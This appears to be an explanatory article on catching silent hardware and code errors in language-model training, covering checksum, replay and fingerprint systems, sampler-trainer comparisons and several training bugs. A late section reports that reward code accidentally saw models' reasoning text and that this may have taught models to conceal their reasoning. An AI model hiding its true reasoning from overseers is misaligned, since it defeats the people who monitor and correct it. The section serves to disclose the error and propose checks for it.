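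Checking this sum can also catch errors outside the final multiplication. The backward pass rebuilds P from newly calculated scores and a normalising number that the forward pass saved for each row. If only one of these is wrong, the rows of P generally no longer add up to 1.

However, the check passes if an error moves weight from one token to another within a row, because the row still adds up to 1. It also doesn't use V, so it can't detect a mistake made when the forward pass multiplies P by V, and it doesn't test the gradients of the queries and keys.

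### How AEGIS works

ByteDance's AEGIS, which Lei and colleagues presented in July 2026, combines these checksums with replay. The checksums run during training and can afford to raise false alarms, because the system reports a fault only after a second, exact test:

1. Immediately after a protected operation, the GPU calculates the two sums. For matrix multiplications and attention, it takes the output's sum from the fp32 accumulator.
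2. If the sums differ by more than the current tolerance, the system saves just enough data to repeat the suspicious part. For a forward multiplication, this is the row of A with the largest discrepancy and the matching row of C, since the weights in B stay in memory anyway.
3. The task joins a queue until the GPU is idle. Large models are often split into stages on different GPUs, and each stage regularly has to wait for data from another. AEGIS uses these pauses, plus a small fixed period at the end of each training step for tasks that didn't fit.
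4. The GPU repeats the calculation and compares the new result with the saved one bit by bit. If they differ, AEGIS reports the GPU, and engineers can remove it and restart from the previous checkpoint.

The tolerance adapts to the job, rising (for example, by doubling) when a difference exceeds it and falling after a period without such differences. This keeps the queue short when the numbers in the model change size, but a burst of hardware errors could also raise the tolerance and hide later, smaller errors.

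In one experiment, the researchers injected errors of various sizes, measured relative to the typical fp32 checksum difference for each operation. When the errors were the same size as that difference, fp32 checksums caught 98% of them and bf16 checksums caught none. The bf16 checksums caught every error only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger. In production, the bf16 version never located a faulty GPU.

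AEGIS also compares the results of calculations that training already does twice. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results after the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. On a healthy GPU running deterministic code, the two results are bitwise identical. AEGIS XORs all the numbers in each result into a short fingerprint, which records whether each bit position has an odd or even number of ones. If the two fingerprints differ, an error occurred in one of the calculations or in memory between them.

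The method requires no tolerance and works for operations without a convenient algebraic identity, such as normalisations and activation functions. The GPU only needs to fingerprint the final result of a chain of calculations, because an error earlier in the chain usually changes that result.

Some errors leave an XOR fingerprint unchanged, such as two bit flips in the same position or any change in the order of the values. Xia and colleagues also use fingerprints in their system, but they add a second one that mixes each value with its position, which makes such errors much less likely to go undetected.

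### What AEGIS found

ByteDance ran AEGIS on its language-model training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours. It detected 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, and only three of the incidents had caused a visible failure, such as a loss of NaN. Another alarm came from a software bug.

Fingerprints caught 12 of the 18 incidents, and algebraic checksums, including related warnings, caught the other six. The checksums ran on only a sample of operations to save time, so these counts don't show that fingerprints are twice as effective.

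In one incident, a single bit of a number saved during the forward pass flipped before the backward pass read it, and the memory's error correction did not report it. Another GPU produced errors in a regular pattern across its output. The researchers traced them to the matrix unit in one small section of the chip, where the ordinary arithmetic circuits gave the right answers on the same inputs.

AEGIS slowed training by 0.86% when it checked only a sample of operations. Checking every operation with row checksums slowed training by about 1.6% on average. Adding column checksums, which also cover the weight gradients, raised this to about 2.4%. The slowdown did not grow noticeably between 128 and 1,024 GPUs.

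Checking a random sample of operations can work well for finding faulty GPUs but poorly for stopping individual errors. If the system checks 10% of operations, it misses 90% of single errors, which go into the weights. But if a faulty GPU makes 20 errors, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

The number of incidents gives a rough rate:

35,000,000 GPU-hours / 18 incidents ≈ 1.9 million GPU-hours per incident.

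On 10,000 GPUs, this is one detected incident about every eight days (194 hours). There were 13 incidents in the first half of the deployment and five in the second. If the halves covered equal GPU-hours, the interval rose from about six days to about 15, probably because engineers were removing the faulty GPUs. The eight-day average is within the range given in *Gemini* (2023), which predicted that silent corruption would affect training on Google's own chips every week or two.

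These rates count only detected incidents, so the true rates could be higher. To look for missed incidents, the researchers periodically ran the same deterministic training task several times and compared the losses, which always matched. They also investigated unexpected crashes and NaNs, and found one more faulty GPU. Its error had occurred outside the main layers of the model, where AEGIS had no checks.

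We can't tell from the one known miss what share of faults AEGIS detects, though finding only one is encouraging. To estimate that share, we would need to know how good the other methods are. If they had independently found ten faulty GPUs and AEGIS had caught nine of them, we could reasonably estimate 90%. The researchers don't report how many of AEGIS's 13 GPUs the other methods would have found. If those methods mostly detect crashes and large changes in the loss, many small errors could have gone undetected by any method.

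AEGIS compares checksum differences between GPUs doing the same work and issues a warning when one difference is far from the rest, for example a million times larger than most. It issued 21 warnings, of which 11 came from GPUs that later proved faulty. Another six came from a single GPU over a month, but no diagnostic could reproduce a fault on it, so nobody knows whether the diagnostics missed a fault or the warnings were false alarms.

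In a separate test, the researchers trained a model ten times on each of eight machines known to be faulty. AEGIS found all eight, while the vendor's diagnostics found two. No single type of check found all eight, which is good evidence for combining several. But the perfect score is weaker evidence of overall reliability, because AEGIS had originally discovered at least one of these machines. A fault that AEGIS can't detect would have been less likely to get into the sample.

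### Replaying suspicious steps

A simpler approach, described in *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, Google, 2025), is to replay a training step only when its metrics look suspicious, and to do so immediately. If a chip made an intermittent error, the second run will usually give a different result, and comparing checksums from each device shows which chip was responsible.

About 0.25% of steps triggered a replay, and 6% of those replays revealed genuine hardware corruption, or about one in every 6,700 steps overall. The other 94% were false alarms, but all the replays together added only about 0.25% to the number of steps. The system identified a newly faulty chip within minutes, while on earlier runs this could take many hours and force engineers to repeat many possibly corrupted steps. However, it can't catch an error that leaves the metrics looking normal.

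If a fault doesn't recur quickly, engineers may have to search the whole cluster for it. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes ByteRobust, a system that runs such a search after diagnostics, a restart and a return to older code have all failed. It divides the machines into groups in two ways and replays a smaller version of the job on each group.

For example, suppose 24 machines are numbered 0 to 23. In the first round, ByteRobust puts consecutive machines in six groups of four. If machine 13 is faulty, the group of 12, 13, 14 and 15 fails. In the second round, it groups machines whose numbers leave the same remainder when divided by 6, and the group of 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Machine 13 is the only machine in both failed groups.

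Two rounds are enough for any number of machines, as long as there are at least as many groups as machines in each group and the fault appears in both rounds. If the fault appears in half of all replays, a single attempt at each round exposes it only a quarter of the time. Engineers can repeat the rounds, but the computing required grows quickly as faults become rarer. Zheng and colleagues estimate that finding a fault that visibly affects the loss in only 0.01% of replays would take as much computing as training about three complete models.

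With ByteRobust, only 1.23% of failures across 19 training jobs, each on at least 9,600 GPUs, required the method. As with Gemini's replays, these are failures that someone noticed, so the figure doesn't show how common silent errors are.

### Replaying the exact workload

A smaller replay may also fail to reproduce the fault, because many defective GPUs make errors only with particular operations and values. SDCHunter, the system Zheng and colleagues built at ByteDance, therefore keeps the failed job's model, checkpoint, data and order of communication in its replay.

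The check starts after a warning sign, such as a loss spike or an unexplained crash, and has two phases. The first phase splits the cluster into two halves that each hold complete copies of the model, and gives both the same data. Each copy hashes the numbers it passes from one stage of the model to the next. On healthy machines the hashes match, so a mismatch identifies a suspicious group of machines. If it is unclear which half is wrong, a third copy is run on spare machines for comparison. This phase replays fewer than 100 steps, and training can resume without the suspicious group within an hour.

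The second phase runs outside the main job. SDCHunter replays the problem on the suspicious group and on a healthy one, and compares the results layer by layer until it finds the first difference. This identifies the GPU responsible, again in under an hour.

Checking every calculation from the start would be impractical because hashing the output of every kernel added 684% to the running time, while the hashes between stages slowed training by less than 4%. Heavy monitoring can also hide the fault. It lowered the error rate on two defective GPUs, probably because it changed the timing of the calculations.

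Comparing hashes works only if healthy machines produce bit-for-bit identical results. ByteDance therefore fixes the random seeds, the choice of kernels and the order in which GPUs combine their results, both in normal training and during replay. The researchers measured a change of less than 0.01% in the time per step, and debugging took 70% less time. Other optimisers can require further changes. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers two models trained with similar hash checks, describes several sources of randomness in Muon, an optimiser that performs additional matrix multiplications. The developers had to switch the affected kernels to deterministic versions.

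SDCHunter had found 40 defective GPUs in production by the time the researchers submitted their paper. These may overlap with AEGIS's 13, since both systems run at ByteDance. The researchers report that SDCHunter detected 100% of the confirmed defective GPUs, but they used SDCHunter to help confirm them. A test with injected faults gives a better idea of what it misses.

| Method | Injected faults found | Average delay | Slowdown |
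|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the loss | 16% | 127 steps | none |
| Watching the size of the gradient | 17% | 109 steps | none |
| Checking that optimiser and normalisation statistics stay within calculated limits | 33% | 25 steps | 1% |
| SDCHunter | 91% | 3 steps | 3.9% |

Most of the injected faults did not visibly disturb the loss. In production, SDCHunter starts only after an anomaly, so these faults would not have triggered it. AEGIS is better suited to finding such errors because it checks during normal training. SDCHunter is more useful when engineers already know that something is wrong but can't tell which of thousands of GPUs caused it.

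### Concentrating on errors that last

TrainSDC, which Xia and colleagues published in August 2026, applies its strictest checks to the calculations that produce the queries and keys for attention, where errors did the most lasting damage in their experiments. It performs these calculations twice and compares fingerprints of the results.

TrainSDC uses a test that needs less computation for most other errors in the forward pass. Each layer adds its output to a running set of numbers for every token. TrainSDC measures how much the typical size of those numbers changes, and compares the change on each GPU with the median of the other GPUs. The changes should be similar because all the GPUs use the same weights on different data. If either test raises an alarm, the program discards the gradients and repeats the step.

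The researchers injected 1,209 faults into the forward pass of each of two small language models. TrainSDC flagged 71% of them on one model and 63% on the other. Detection depended heavily on how many values each fault changed.

| Values changed by each fault | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 78% |

TrainSDC flagged every fault in the query and key calculations. Many of the faults it missed were in the attention weights and scores, which are computed later, so repeating the query and key calculations doesn't test them. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps (0.06%). It slowed training by 1.65% on the Llama model and 6.76% on the Qwen model.

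Despite the misses, the final losses were almost normal. With faults affecting ten values, they were within 0.0001 of the fault-free runs, and with faults affecting 100,000 values, they were about 0.0006 too high. Much of this is due to TrainSDC's third component, which multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and divides the gradients by the same number afterwards. This component doesn't detect faults. The final gradients are the same, but they are larger during the backward pass, which changes how a flipped bit affects them.

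A bf16 number stores its exponent as a binary code. A gradient of 2⁻²⁰ has the exponent code 01101011. If a fault changes the fourth digit from 0 to 1, the gradient becomes 65,536 times too large. Multiplying the original gradient by 2¹⁵ changes the code to 01111010, where the fourth digit is already 1. The same fault now changes that digit to 0 and makes the gradient 65,536 times too small. This effectively drops one gradient from the update, which is far less harmful than including one that is far too large.

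When faults changed ten values, this scaling alone reduced the excess loss from 0.0172 to 0.0003 on the Llama model and from 0.0230 to 0.0011 on the Qwen model. When faults changed 100,000 values, scaling alone failed, and training needed all three components. Scaling also helps only with flipped bits. If a chip or a kernel returns a gradient that is wrong by a fixed percentage, scaling all the gradients up and down again leaves that percentage unchanged.

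## Would checks built for faulty chips catch faulty code?

Some would, depending on what they compare. Replay, fingerprints and comparisons between machines all compare two results from the same program. This exposes a faulty chip because its errors usually appear only some of the time, or on only one machine. But a kernel that leaves out part of a calculation does so on every replay and every machine, so its wrong results agree.

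Replay tests whether a kernel returns the same output twice for the same input. Algebraic checks instead test whether the output has a property that the intended mathematics requires. For example, a checksum compares a sum over the output with the sum the correct output would have, which takes much less work to predict than the correct output itself. This can catch a repeatable code error, but only if the error changes the sum.

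### Five code errors

None of the studies described so far ran the same set of code errors through all of these checks, so the table below is our own analysis, based on how each check works. We assume that the error is larger than the allowance for rounding.

| Code error | Replay, fingerprints, other machines | Plain row sums | Sums with random signs | Attention check | Independent implementation |
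|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix product skips a block of terms | No | Yes | Yes | Not applicable | Yes |
| Matrix product swaps two output columns | No | No | Yes, within a few calls | Not applicable | Yes |
| Attention omits the factor 1/√D | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Softmax in attention divides by the wrong total | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two threads race | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |

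Suppose each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of 4,096 products, and the kernel skips the last 64. If the products have random signs, each output is typically off by √(64/4,096), or an eighth of its usual size. The predicted row sums, A(B1), include the skipped terms, so they differ from the row sums of the result. The check catches the error only if separate code calculates A(B1). If the check runs inside the kernel and uses the same faulty loop, it skips the same terms and the sums match.

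Swapping two output columns leaves every row sum unchanged. Column sums would usually reveal the swap, but AEGIS, ByteDance's system that combines checksums with replay, uses them only for weight gradients. Lei and colleagues chose row sums alone for the other matrix multiplications because this requires saving less data.

Code errors repeat on every call, so replay can't detect them, but a weak algebraic check becomes much stronger when it is repeated with fresh random signs. A single check misses a swap of two columns if both get the same sign, which happens half the time. Because the kernel makes the same swap on every call, ten checks with fresh signs would all miss it only about once in a thousand times.

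Even row and column sums together can miss an error. In *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic*, Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi (2026) point out that four errors of equal size at the corners of a rectangle, with alternating signs, leave all the sums unchanged. Their check, for multiplications of 8-bit integers, weights the columns by successive powers of a random number and works modulo a large prime. It repeats this with three random numbers.

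Integer arithmetic needs no allowance for rounding, so the check can detect an error of 1 in a single output. For matrices of 16,384 × 16,384, the chance of missing a wrong product is below 2⁻¹⁴¹. At that size on an H100, the check took 49% as long as the multiplication. For matrices four times as wide, it took 11% as long. Training mostly uses floating-point numbers, where the check must allow for rounding and can miss errors smaller than that allowance.

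Omitting the attention scale produces the wrong weights, but they still add up to 1. The column sums of dV therefore match those of dO, and checksums on the matrix multiplications pass because the multiplications are correct. The attention check would fail if only the forward or only the backward pass omitted the scale, since the backward pass would then rebuild the weights from scores that didn't match the saved normalising numbers. But if a model writes both kernels from the same mistaken formula, the check won't detect the error.

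A wrong Softmax total is easier to detect. For example, the three weights of 1/4 from Sarkar's faulty Softmax kernel add up to 3/4 instead of 1. If every row added up to 3/4, the column sums of dV would be 3/4 of those of dO.

### Alarms that replay would dismiss

A system built to catch faulty chips may discard a correct alarm about a code error. AEGIS treats a failed checksum as rounding if replaying the computation gives the same result bit for bit, which it would with a repeatable code error.

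The tolerance would also rise. If the mismatch were 1,000 times the tolerance, ten doublings would stop the alarm, though it would return whenever the tolerance fell again. Comparing GPUs wouldn't help, because they would all have similar mismatches. Lei and colleagues don't discuss this case, but these outcomes follow from their design.

If two sums disagree by more than rounding can explain, and a replay gives exactly the same result, the code is a more likely cause than the chip. Engineers could record these alarms as possible code errors instead of discarding them. They would need a limit calculated from the expected rounding errors, because AEGIS's tolerance adapts to past mismatches, and the mismatches from a kernel with too little precision would raise the tolerance used to check it.

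### Code errors that vary between runs

Replay and fingerprints can catch code errors whose effects change from one run to the next. AEGIS caught one in production. ByteDance's training framework read invalid input data, which led a kernel to write outside its own memory. The recomputed result differed from the original, so the fingerprints didn't match.

Such errors can vary because the damage depends on what is stored nearby at the time. The incident shows that fingerprints can catch some memory errors, but not that they catch wrong formulas, which would produce the same fingerprint twice. It also doesn't give a detection rate, since we don't know how many code errors AEGIS missed.

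Races are harder to catch this way because the timing may hardly change between two runs on the same GPU. *RESOLVE* (Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that deliberately changes the timing. The tool first records which memory locations several threads use. It then delays some of the accesses to those locations and compares all of the kernel's memory, bit by bit, with the memory from an undisturbed run.

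They tried this on 100 KernelBench kernels that GPT-5.6 Sol had written and that had passed the benchmark's tests. The tool found no possible conflicts between threads in 41 of them, so these needed no delays. Testing took a median of 88 seconds per kernel, while inserting delays at random had taken hours. The full system, which also includes proofs, found that two of the 100 kernels were incorrect.

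The researchers also tested three "mega-kernels", which run an entire model in a single launch. They found four previously unreported problems, including two clear bugs. All four involved memory shared between separate blocks of threads. Only 8 of the 100 ordinary kernels had possible conflicts in that kind of memory, so larger kernels may need tests that smaller ones rarely need.

Some correct kernels also vary between runs because they add numbers in whatever order the threads finish. Only one of the 100 kernels did this, so requiring identical results would reject few correct kernels. Replay can't detect a race that never affects the output. Zhang and colleagues found such a race in a Softmax kernel that discards the affected value.

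RESOLVE uses bitwise comparison only to find errors that depend on timing and to check its simplified copies of each kernel. It uses a proof over the real numbers to show that a kernel computes the right function. AI agents write the specification for that proof from the trusted reference alone, so a mistake in the new kernel can't influence the specification.

A race can also look like a hardware fault. If AEGIS replayed a kernel with a race and got different bits, it would report the GPU, and engineers might remove a healthy machine. Checking which GPUs repeat the error helps tell the two apart. All of AEGIS's confirmed hardware faults were reproducible on the same GPU, while a race can appear on any GPU that runs the kernel.

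### Comparing with an independent implementation

To catch an error such as a missing attention scale, a training program must compare the kernel's output with that of an independent implementation. It could save the inputs from a small random sample of kernel calls and run the same operation on them with the other implementation. That implementation might come from a vendor's library or from someone who worked only from the mathematical definition. A second kernel from the same model and prompt would be a poor choice because it could contain the same mistake.

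Correct implementations seldom match bit for bit, so the comparison needs an error limit calculated for each input, as in Shi's tool. Checking calls during training has an important advantage over testing beforehand because it uses the values that actually arise. For instance, the large gradient errors in FlashAttention-3 appeared on inputs saved late in a run but not on inputs from healthy runs.

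### The gap between sampler and trainer

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, already provides a comparison of this kind. A language model writes answers, a program scores them, and a training program calculates gradients and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually generate the answers with a separate, fast inference program called the sampler.

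Both programs can calculate a probability for every token in an answer. Even with identical weights, these probabilities differ because the programs use different kernels, orders of addition and number formats, as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Many systems already calculate both sets of probabilities, so comparing them takes little extra computation.

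Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the normal size of this gap in two small models. They first had to separate it from the effect of outdated weights, because a sampler may keep using old weights while the trainer updates its own. Let q be the sampler's probability for a token, p_old the trainer's probability with the same weights, and p_new its probability with the latest weights. Then

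log p_new − log q = (log p_new − log p_old) + (log p_old − log q).

The first bracket measures the change in weights, and the second measures the numerical gap. The numerical gap was below 0.001 per token with a bf16 sampler and about 0.02 with an FP8 sampler, or a 2% difference in probability. The gap stayed roughly constant over the 40 training steps, while the effect of outdated weights grew about a hundredfold. A sudden rise in the gap would therefore be a useful warning, but an error present from the start would be part of the normal level.

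The sampler and trainer can disagree far more on a single token's probability than they do on average. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found log-probability gaps of nearly 1.0, which means one probability was about 2.7 times the other. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports tokens with a probability above 0.4 in the sampler and only 0.01 in the trainer, although the other tokens in the same answer differed by about 0.001. The developers filtered out tokens with large gaps, which protects training but could hide a code error unless someone tracks how many tokens the filter removes.

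Developers already use the average gap as a test. NVIDIA's *Add New Models*, a guide to its NeMo RL library, calculates the average of exp(|log p − log q|), where p is the trainer's probability for each token. An average of 1 means exact agreement. The guide's example results range from 1.01 to 1.04, and it recommends investigating anything above 1.05. Thinking Machines' *RL Hyperparameters* instead uses the KL divergence between the sampler and the model being trained. It notes that training has been stable when this is below 0.01, and treats higher values as a sign of possible numerical trouble.

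According to NVIDIA, a large gap can come from weights copied in the wrong order, weights that the sampler doesn't update, or mistakes in the sampler's cache of earlier tokens. But a fixed threshold can miss small errors, just as a fixed tolerance in a kernel test can. An error that raised the average from 1.01 to 1.04 would still pass. The test uses only tokens that the sampler chose. For a stricter test, NVIDIA recommends a second run with tokens chosen by the training program.

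A large gap doesn't prove that the code is wrong. NVIDIA's *DTensor Tensor Parallel Accuracy Issue* describes a case where the average gap spiked repeatedly and drifted upwards in a model split across several GPUs. The engineers attributed this to kernels whose rounding depends on the batch size, and to sums that combine partial results from different GPUs. For another model, using the same batch size in both calculations removed the discrepancy they were investigating.

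One of their results is hard to explain by rounding alone. A reward model, which scores answers, had a validation loss of 0.6035 when it wasn't split and 0.5864 when it was split four ways. Both figures stayed the same to four digits when the engineers turned off lower-precision arithmetic. Changing the precision should normally affect rounding more than changing the order of addition does. Either the precision setting had no effect, or something besides rounding differed between the split and unsplit versions.

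### What happens when both programs share their code

Developers want to close the gap between the sampler and the trainer because it can ruin training. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance began to suspect this gap after four runs collapsed and the usual fixes failed. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch*, a 30-billion-parameter model's training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 with an ordinary sampler, but reached 0.753 with one that matched the trainer bit for bit.

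The same paper describes a self-comparison that missed a problem. In one run, the trainer measured how much the model had changed by comparing its new probabilities with probabilities it had computed earlier. This measure stayed nearly flat for about 700 steps, even though the reward had already begun to fall. In another run, which took the earlier probabilities from the sampler, the measure rose noticeably.

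vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how engineers made a trainer and sampler bitwise identical by using the same forward operations in both. The run took 2.4 times as long as the ordinary version. The two programs still had separate copies of the model code, and the engineers plan to replace these with a single shared copy so that accidental changes can't make them differ.

Sharing code in this way also removes the independent comparison. If both programs use an attention kernel that omits the 1/√D factor, the gap is zero even though the attention is wrong. Requiring a gap of exactly zero is an excellent test of whatever the programs don't share, such as the copying of weights, but developers need a third implementation to test the shared kernels.

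Comparing a trainer with a sampler tests only the forward pass, because samplers don't calculate gradients. Pretraining normally has no sampler, but developers could run a saved checkpoint through an inference program on some of the training text and compare the token probabilities. This could expose a wrong activation function that the model had adapted to during training. Developers would still need a separate reference to check the backward pass.

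### How many calls to check

The estimates below are our own. An error that occurs in every call will appear in the first check able to detect it. Suppose instead that an error occurs in a fraction f of calls, and the program checks a random fraction p of all calls. Each call has probability pf of being both wrong and checked, so finding the error takes 1/(pf) calls on average.

To convert calls into training steps, we can use the larger model from Lei and colleagues' speed tests. It had 32 layers and trained on 768 sequences per step. If every sequence needs one forward attention call per layer, one step contains 32 × 768 = 24,576 calls. Checking 1% of them gives these averages:

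| How often the error occurs | Calls until detection | Training steps until detection |
|---|---|---|
| Every call | 100 | Less than 1 |
| 1 call in 1,000 | 100,000 | About 4 |
| 1 call in 1,000,000 | 100 million | About 4,100 |

For their smaller, 24-layer model, the last figure would be about 5,400 steps. These are averages, and detection has a 37% chance of taking longer. The program would need to run for about 12,200 steps to have a 95% chance of finding the one-in-a-million error in the larger model. That error would occur about once every 41 steps, so on average roughly 100 wrong calls would occur before the program caught one.

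Sampling is more efficient for code errors than for hardware faults in one respect. The program can find a faulty chip only by checking calculations on that chip, but it can usually find a code error by checking calculations on any machine of the same type.

If the reference takes r times as long as the kernel, checking a fraction p of calls adds about pr times the kernel's own running time. For example, a reference that takes three times as long would add 3% at a 1% sampling rate. This assumes the added time is proportional to the sampling rate, which is roughly what Lei and colleagues measured for their checksums.

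Shi's output checks take a median of 83 times as long as the kernel, so running them on 1% of calls would add 83% to kernel time. To keep the added time to 1%, the program could check only one call in 8,300. At that rate, finding the one-in-a-million error would take an average of about 338,000 steps.

Separate machines could run the slow checks without holding up training. If the queries, keys and values were all as wide as the smaller model's layers, each attention call in that model would have about 200 megabytes of bf16 inputs. Saving the inputs to 1% of the calls would produce about 37 gigabytes per step, or 0.3 gigabytes for each of the 128 GPUs in the smallest of those tests.

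Choosing which calls to check can help much more than increasing the sampling rate. Rare code errors often depend on an unusual condition, such as a partly filled final block or a sequence that starts in the middle of a chunk. Suppose the one-in-a-million error occurs only in a category that makes up 0.1% of calls. Checking every call in that category takes a tenth as many checks as a 1% random sample, and finds the error the first time it occurs, after about 41 steps instead of 4,100. Engineers have to guess the right category in advance, so they would still need a random sample of the other calls.

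## How are silent mistakes in the wider training program found?

Kernels return their results to a larger program that averages losses, exchanges gradients between GPUs, updates the optimiser and draws random numbers. A mistake in that program can spoil a run even if every kernel is correct. In four recent incidents, such mistakes lasted from days to years. None of the accounts says that AI wrote the faulty code.

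### An average of averages

A large batch can need more memory than a GPU has. Gradient accumulation avoids this by splitting the batch into smaller ones, computing a gradient for each, and combining the gradients before the optimiser updates the weights. The result should be the same as for the full batch, apart from rounding.

A language model's loss is an average over all the tokens it has to predict. Several popular libraries instead calculated an average for each small batch and then averaged those averages. The two methods generally agree only if every small batch has the same number of tokens. Suppose the first has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2, and the second has 900 tokens with an average loss of 3:

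correct loss = (100 × 2 + 900 × 3) / 1,000 = 2.9

average of averages = (2 + 3) / 2 = 2.5

The gradient is wrong in the same way. Each token should have a weight of 1/1,000. The faulty method gives tokens in the short batch a weight of 1/200 and those in the long batch 1/1,800, so a token in the short batch counts nine times as much as one in the long batch.

*Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) describes how Daniel and Michael Han, who run the fine-tuning library Unsloth, traced the error. They trained on 16 sequences per step, either all at once or in up to 16 pieces, and the loss was always higher with more pieces. Other researchers had already found the same gap when accumulating gradients in fp32, which was evidence against the popular theory that rounding caused it. The loss curves matched once the Hans stopped dividing by the number of tokens, which showed that the denominator was wrong.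 Their fix counts the tokens in the whole batch first, then divides by that total.

Engineers can't rely on the direction of the error to detect it, because the faulty loss can be lower than the correct one, as in the example above. The post also offers a proof that the faulty loss is always higher, but the proof assumes that each small batch has the same total loss, however long it is.

A researcher first reported the problem in 2021. Another rediscovered it in October 2024, and Unsloth and Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used training library, fixed it within about a week. The bug went unfixed for at least three years, even though anyone could have exposed it by comparing two settings that should give the same result. It does no harm when all the small batches have equal numbers of tokens, so a test with sequences of one fixed length would have missed it.

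The count should also exclude the first token in each sequence. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so the first token is not a prediction target. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the trainer now excludes it. A related mistake affected DeepSpeed, a library for distributed training. According to DeepSpeed's *Fix shared loss gradient accumulation*, some losses combined two forward passes, but the program divided only one part of the gradient by the number of small batches. With 16 small batches, the other part would be 16 times too large.

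### Two GPUs with the same random weights

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes a mistake in the training of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter language model. To fit the model in memory, the program split its weight matrices between two GPUs, a method called tensor parallelism. Each GPU filled its share with random starting values, but both used the same seed, the number that determines which values are drawn. The two shares therefore started out correlated instead of independent.

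Different starting values allow the units in a layer to learn different things. If two units start with identical incoming and outgoing weights, they give the same output and receive the same gradient. Each update then leaves them identical, so the two effectively act as one unit.

The loss fell smoothly for the first two days. After about 1 trillion of the planned 11 trillion tokens, the developers compared the model's benchmark scores with those of SmolLM2, an earlier model with 1.7 billion parameters, at the same stage of training. The new model was doing worse, despite being larger and having better data.

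The developers had tested the other changes since SmolLM2 in short trials. But the 3-billion-parameter trials had also used tensor parallelism, so comparing them with each other couldn't reveal a fault they shared. The developers then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without tensor parallelism, and the version trained with it had a higher loss and lower scores. Adding each GPU's number to the random seed removed the gap.

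Once the developers had noticed the poor scores, they found and fixed the bug in less than a day. They restarted training from the beginning, discarding two days of work on 384 GPUs, or about 18,000 GPU-hours. The bug may also have affected the earlier choice of optimiser. The team had chosen the older AdamW because two newer optimisers often diverged in the 3-billion-parameter trials. They later suspected that the seed bug had caused the divergence, but haven't confirmed it.

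The developers caught this mistake because they had saved scores from an earlier model at many points in its training. Checksums and replay could not have caught it, because the GPUs did all the arithmetic correctly.

### A compiler that dropped the likeliest word

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes a numerical fault in the software that serves its Claude models to users. The fault didn't affect the models' weights, but the same kind of fault could affect training, because reinforcement learning uses similar software to generate answers.

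The serving program picks each token by calculating a probability for every possible next token and choosing among the most likely. Claude's program calculated these probabilities in bf16, but the compiler for Google's TPU chips converted some operations to fp32. The most likely token could then differ between operations, and the program sometimes dropped that token altogether.

In a simplified example, suppose the best token has a score of 10.02. Neighbouring bf16 values are 1/16 apart at this size, so the score rounds to 10 in bf16. If one operation finds the highest score in fp32 and a second keeps only tokens whose bf16 scores reach it, the second drops the best token, because 10 is less than 10.02.

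In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for an occasional missing token. In late August 2025, they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper fault that the workaround had hidden. A fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

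The fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for about ten days according to the postmortem's dates, or almost two weeks according to InfoQ (2025). It probably affected some requests to Claude Opus 3 for longer, since Anthropic did not reverse the change for that model until September 12.

User complaints exposed the problem, which Anthropic's own evaluations had missed, partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad word. Diagnosis was harder because two unrelated faults were causing other symptoms at the same time, privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the compiler fault could appear or disappear when they turned on debugging tools. Anthropic switched to an exact method for finding the most likely tokens, moved more of the calculation to fp32, and began running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

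AI can also search for bugs in the compiler itself. Lebar (2026), in *Finding miscompiles for fun not profit*, describes running AI agents over the code of LLVM, the compiler project that Triton uses to produce machine code. In one afternoon, for more than $10,000, the agents found hundreds of plausible bugs, including many that would make the compiler produce wrong programs. Early experiments with a newer model suggested that the cost per serious bug might fall to about a fifth.

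### Reasoning text that reached the reward

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers often avoid rewarding or penalising this text, because a model could learn to make its reasoning look acceptable while hiding what it intends to do.

In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had allowed reward code to see this reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected episodes involved using a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic considers it plausible that the error made the models better at concealing their reasoning, but doesn't know how large the effect was. Anthropic describes the error but doesn't explain how engineers discovered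 it.

The reward code may have calculated every score as written, but it used information it should not have received. A test of the arithmetic would pass, and the reward could still rise normally.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that simple checks would probably have found the error. One such check is to read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code receives. If 8% of examples contain reasoning text, the chance of seeing at least one of them is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or 99.98%. An earlier, separate error in Claude Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so reading 100 random samples would have had at most about a 1% chance of exposing it.

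A second check can run automatically on far more episodes. It changes the reasoning text, leaves everything else the same and tests whether the reward changes. The reward must not depend on the reasoning, so this is a metamorphic test like those for kernels. It would take about 30,000 random episodes to have a 95% chance of catching an error that affects one episode in 10,000. Some reward models give slightly different scores for the same input, so the test would have to allow for that variation.

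### Rules learned from healthy runs

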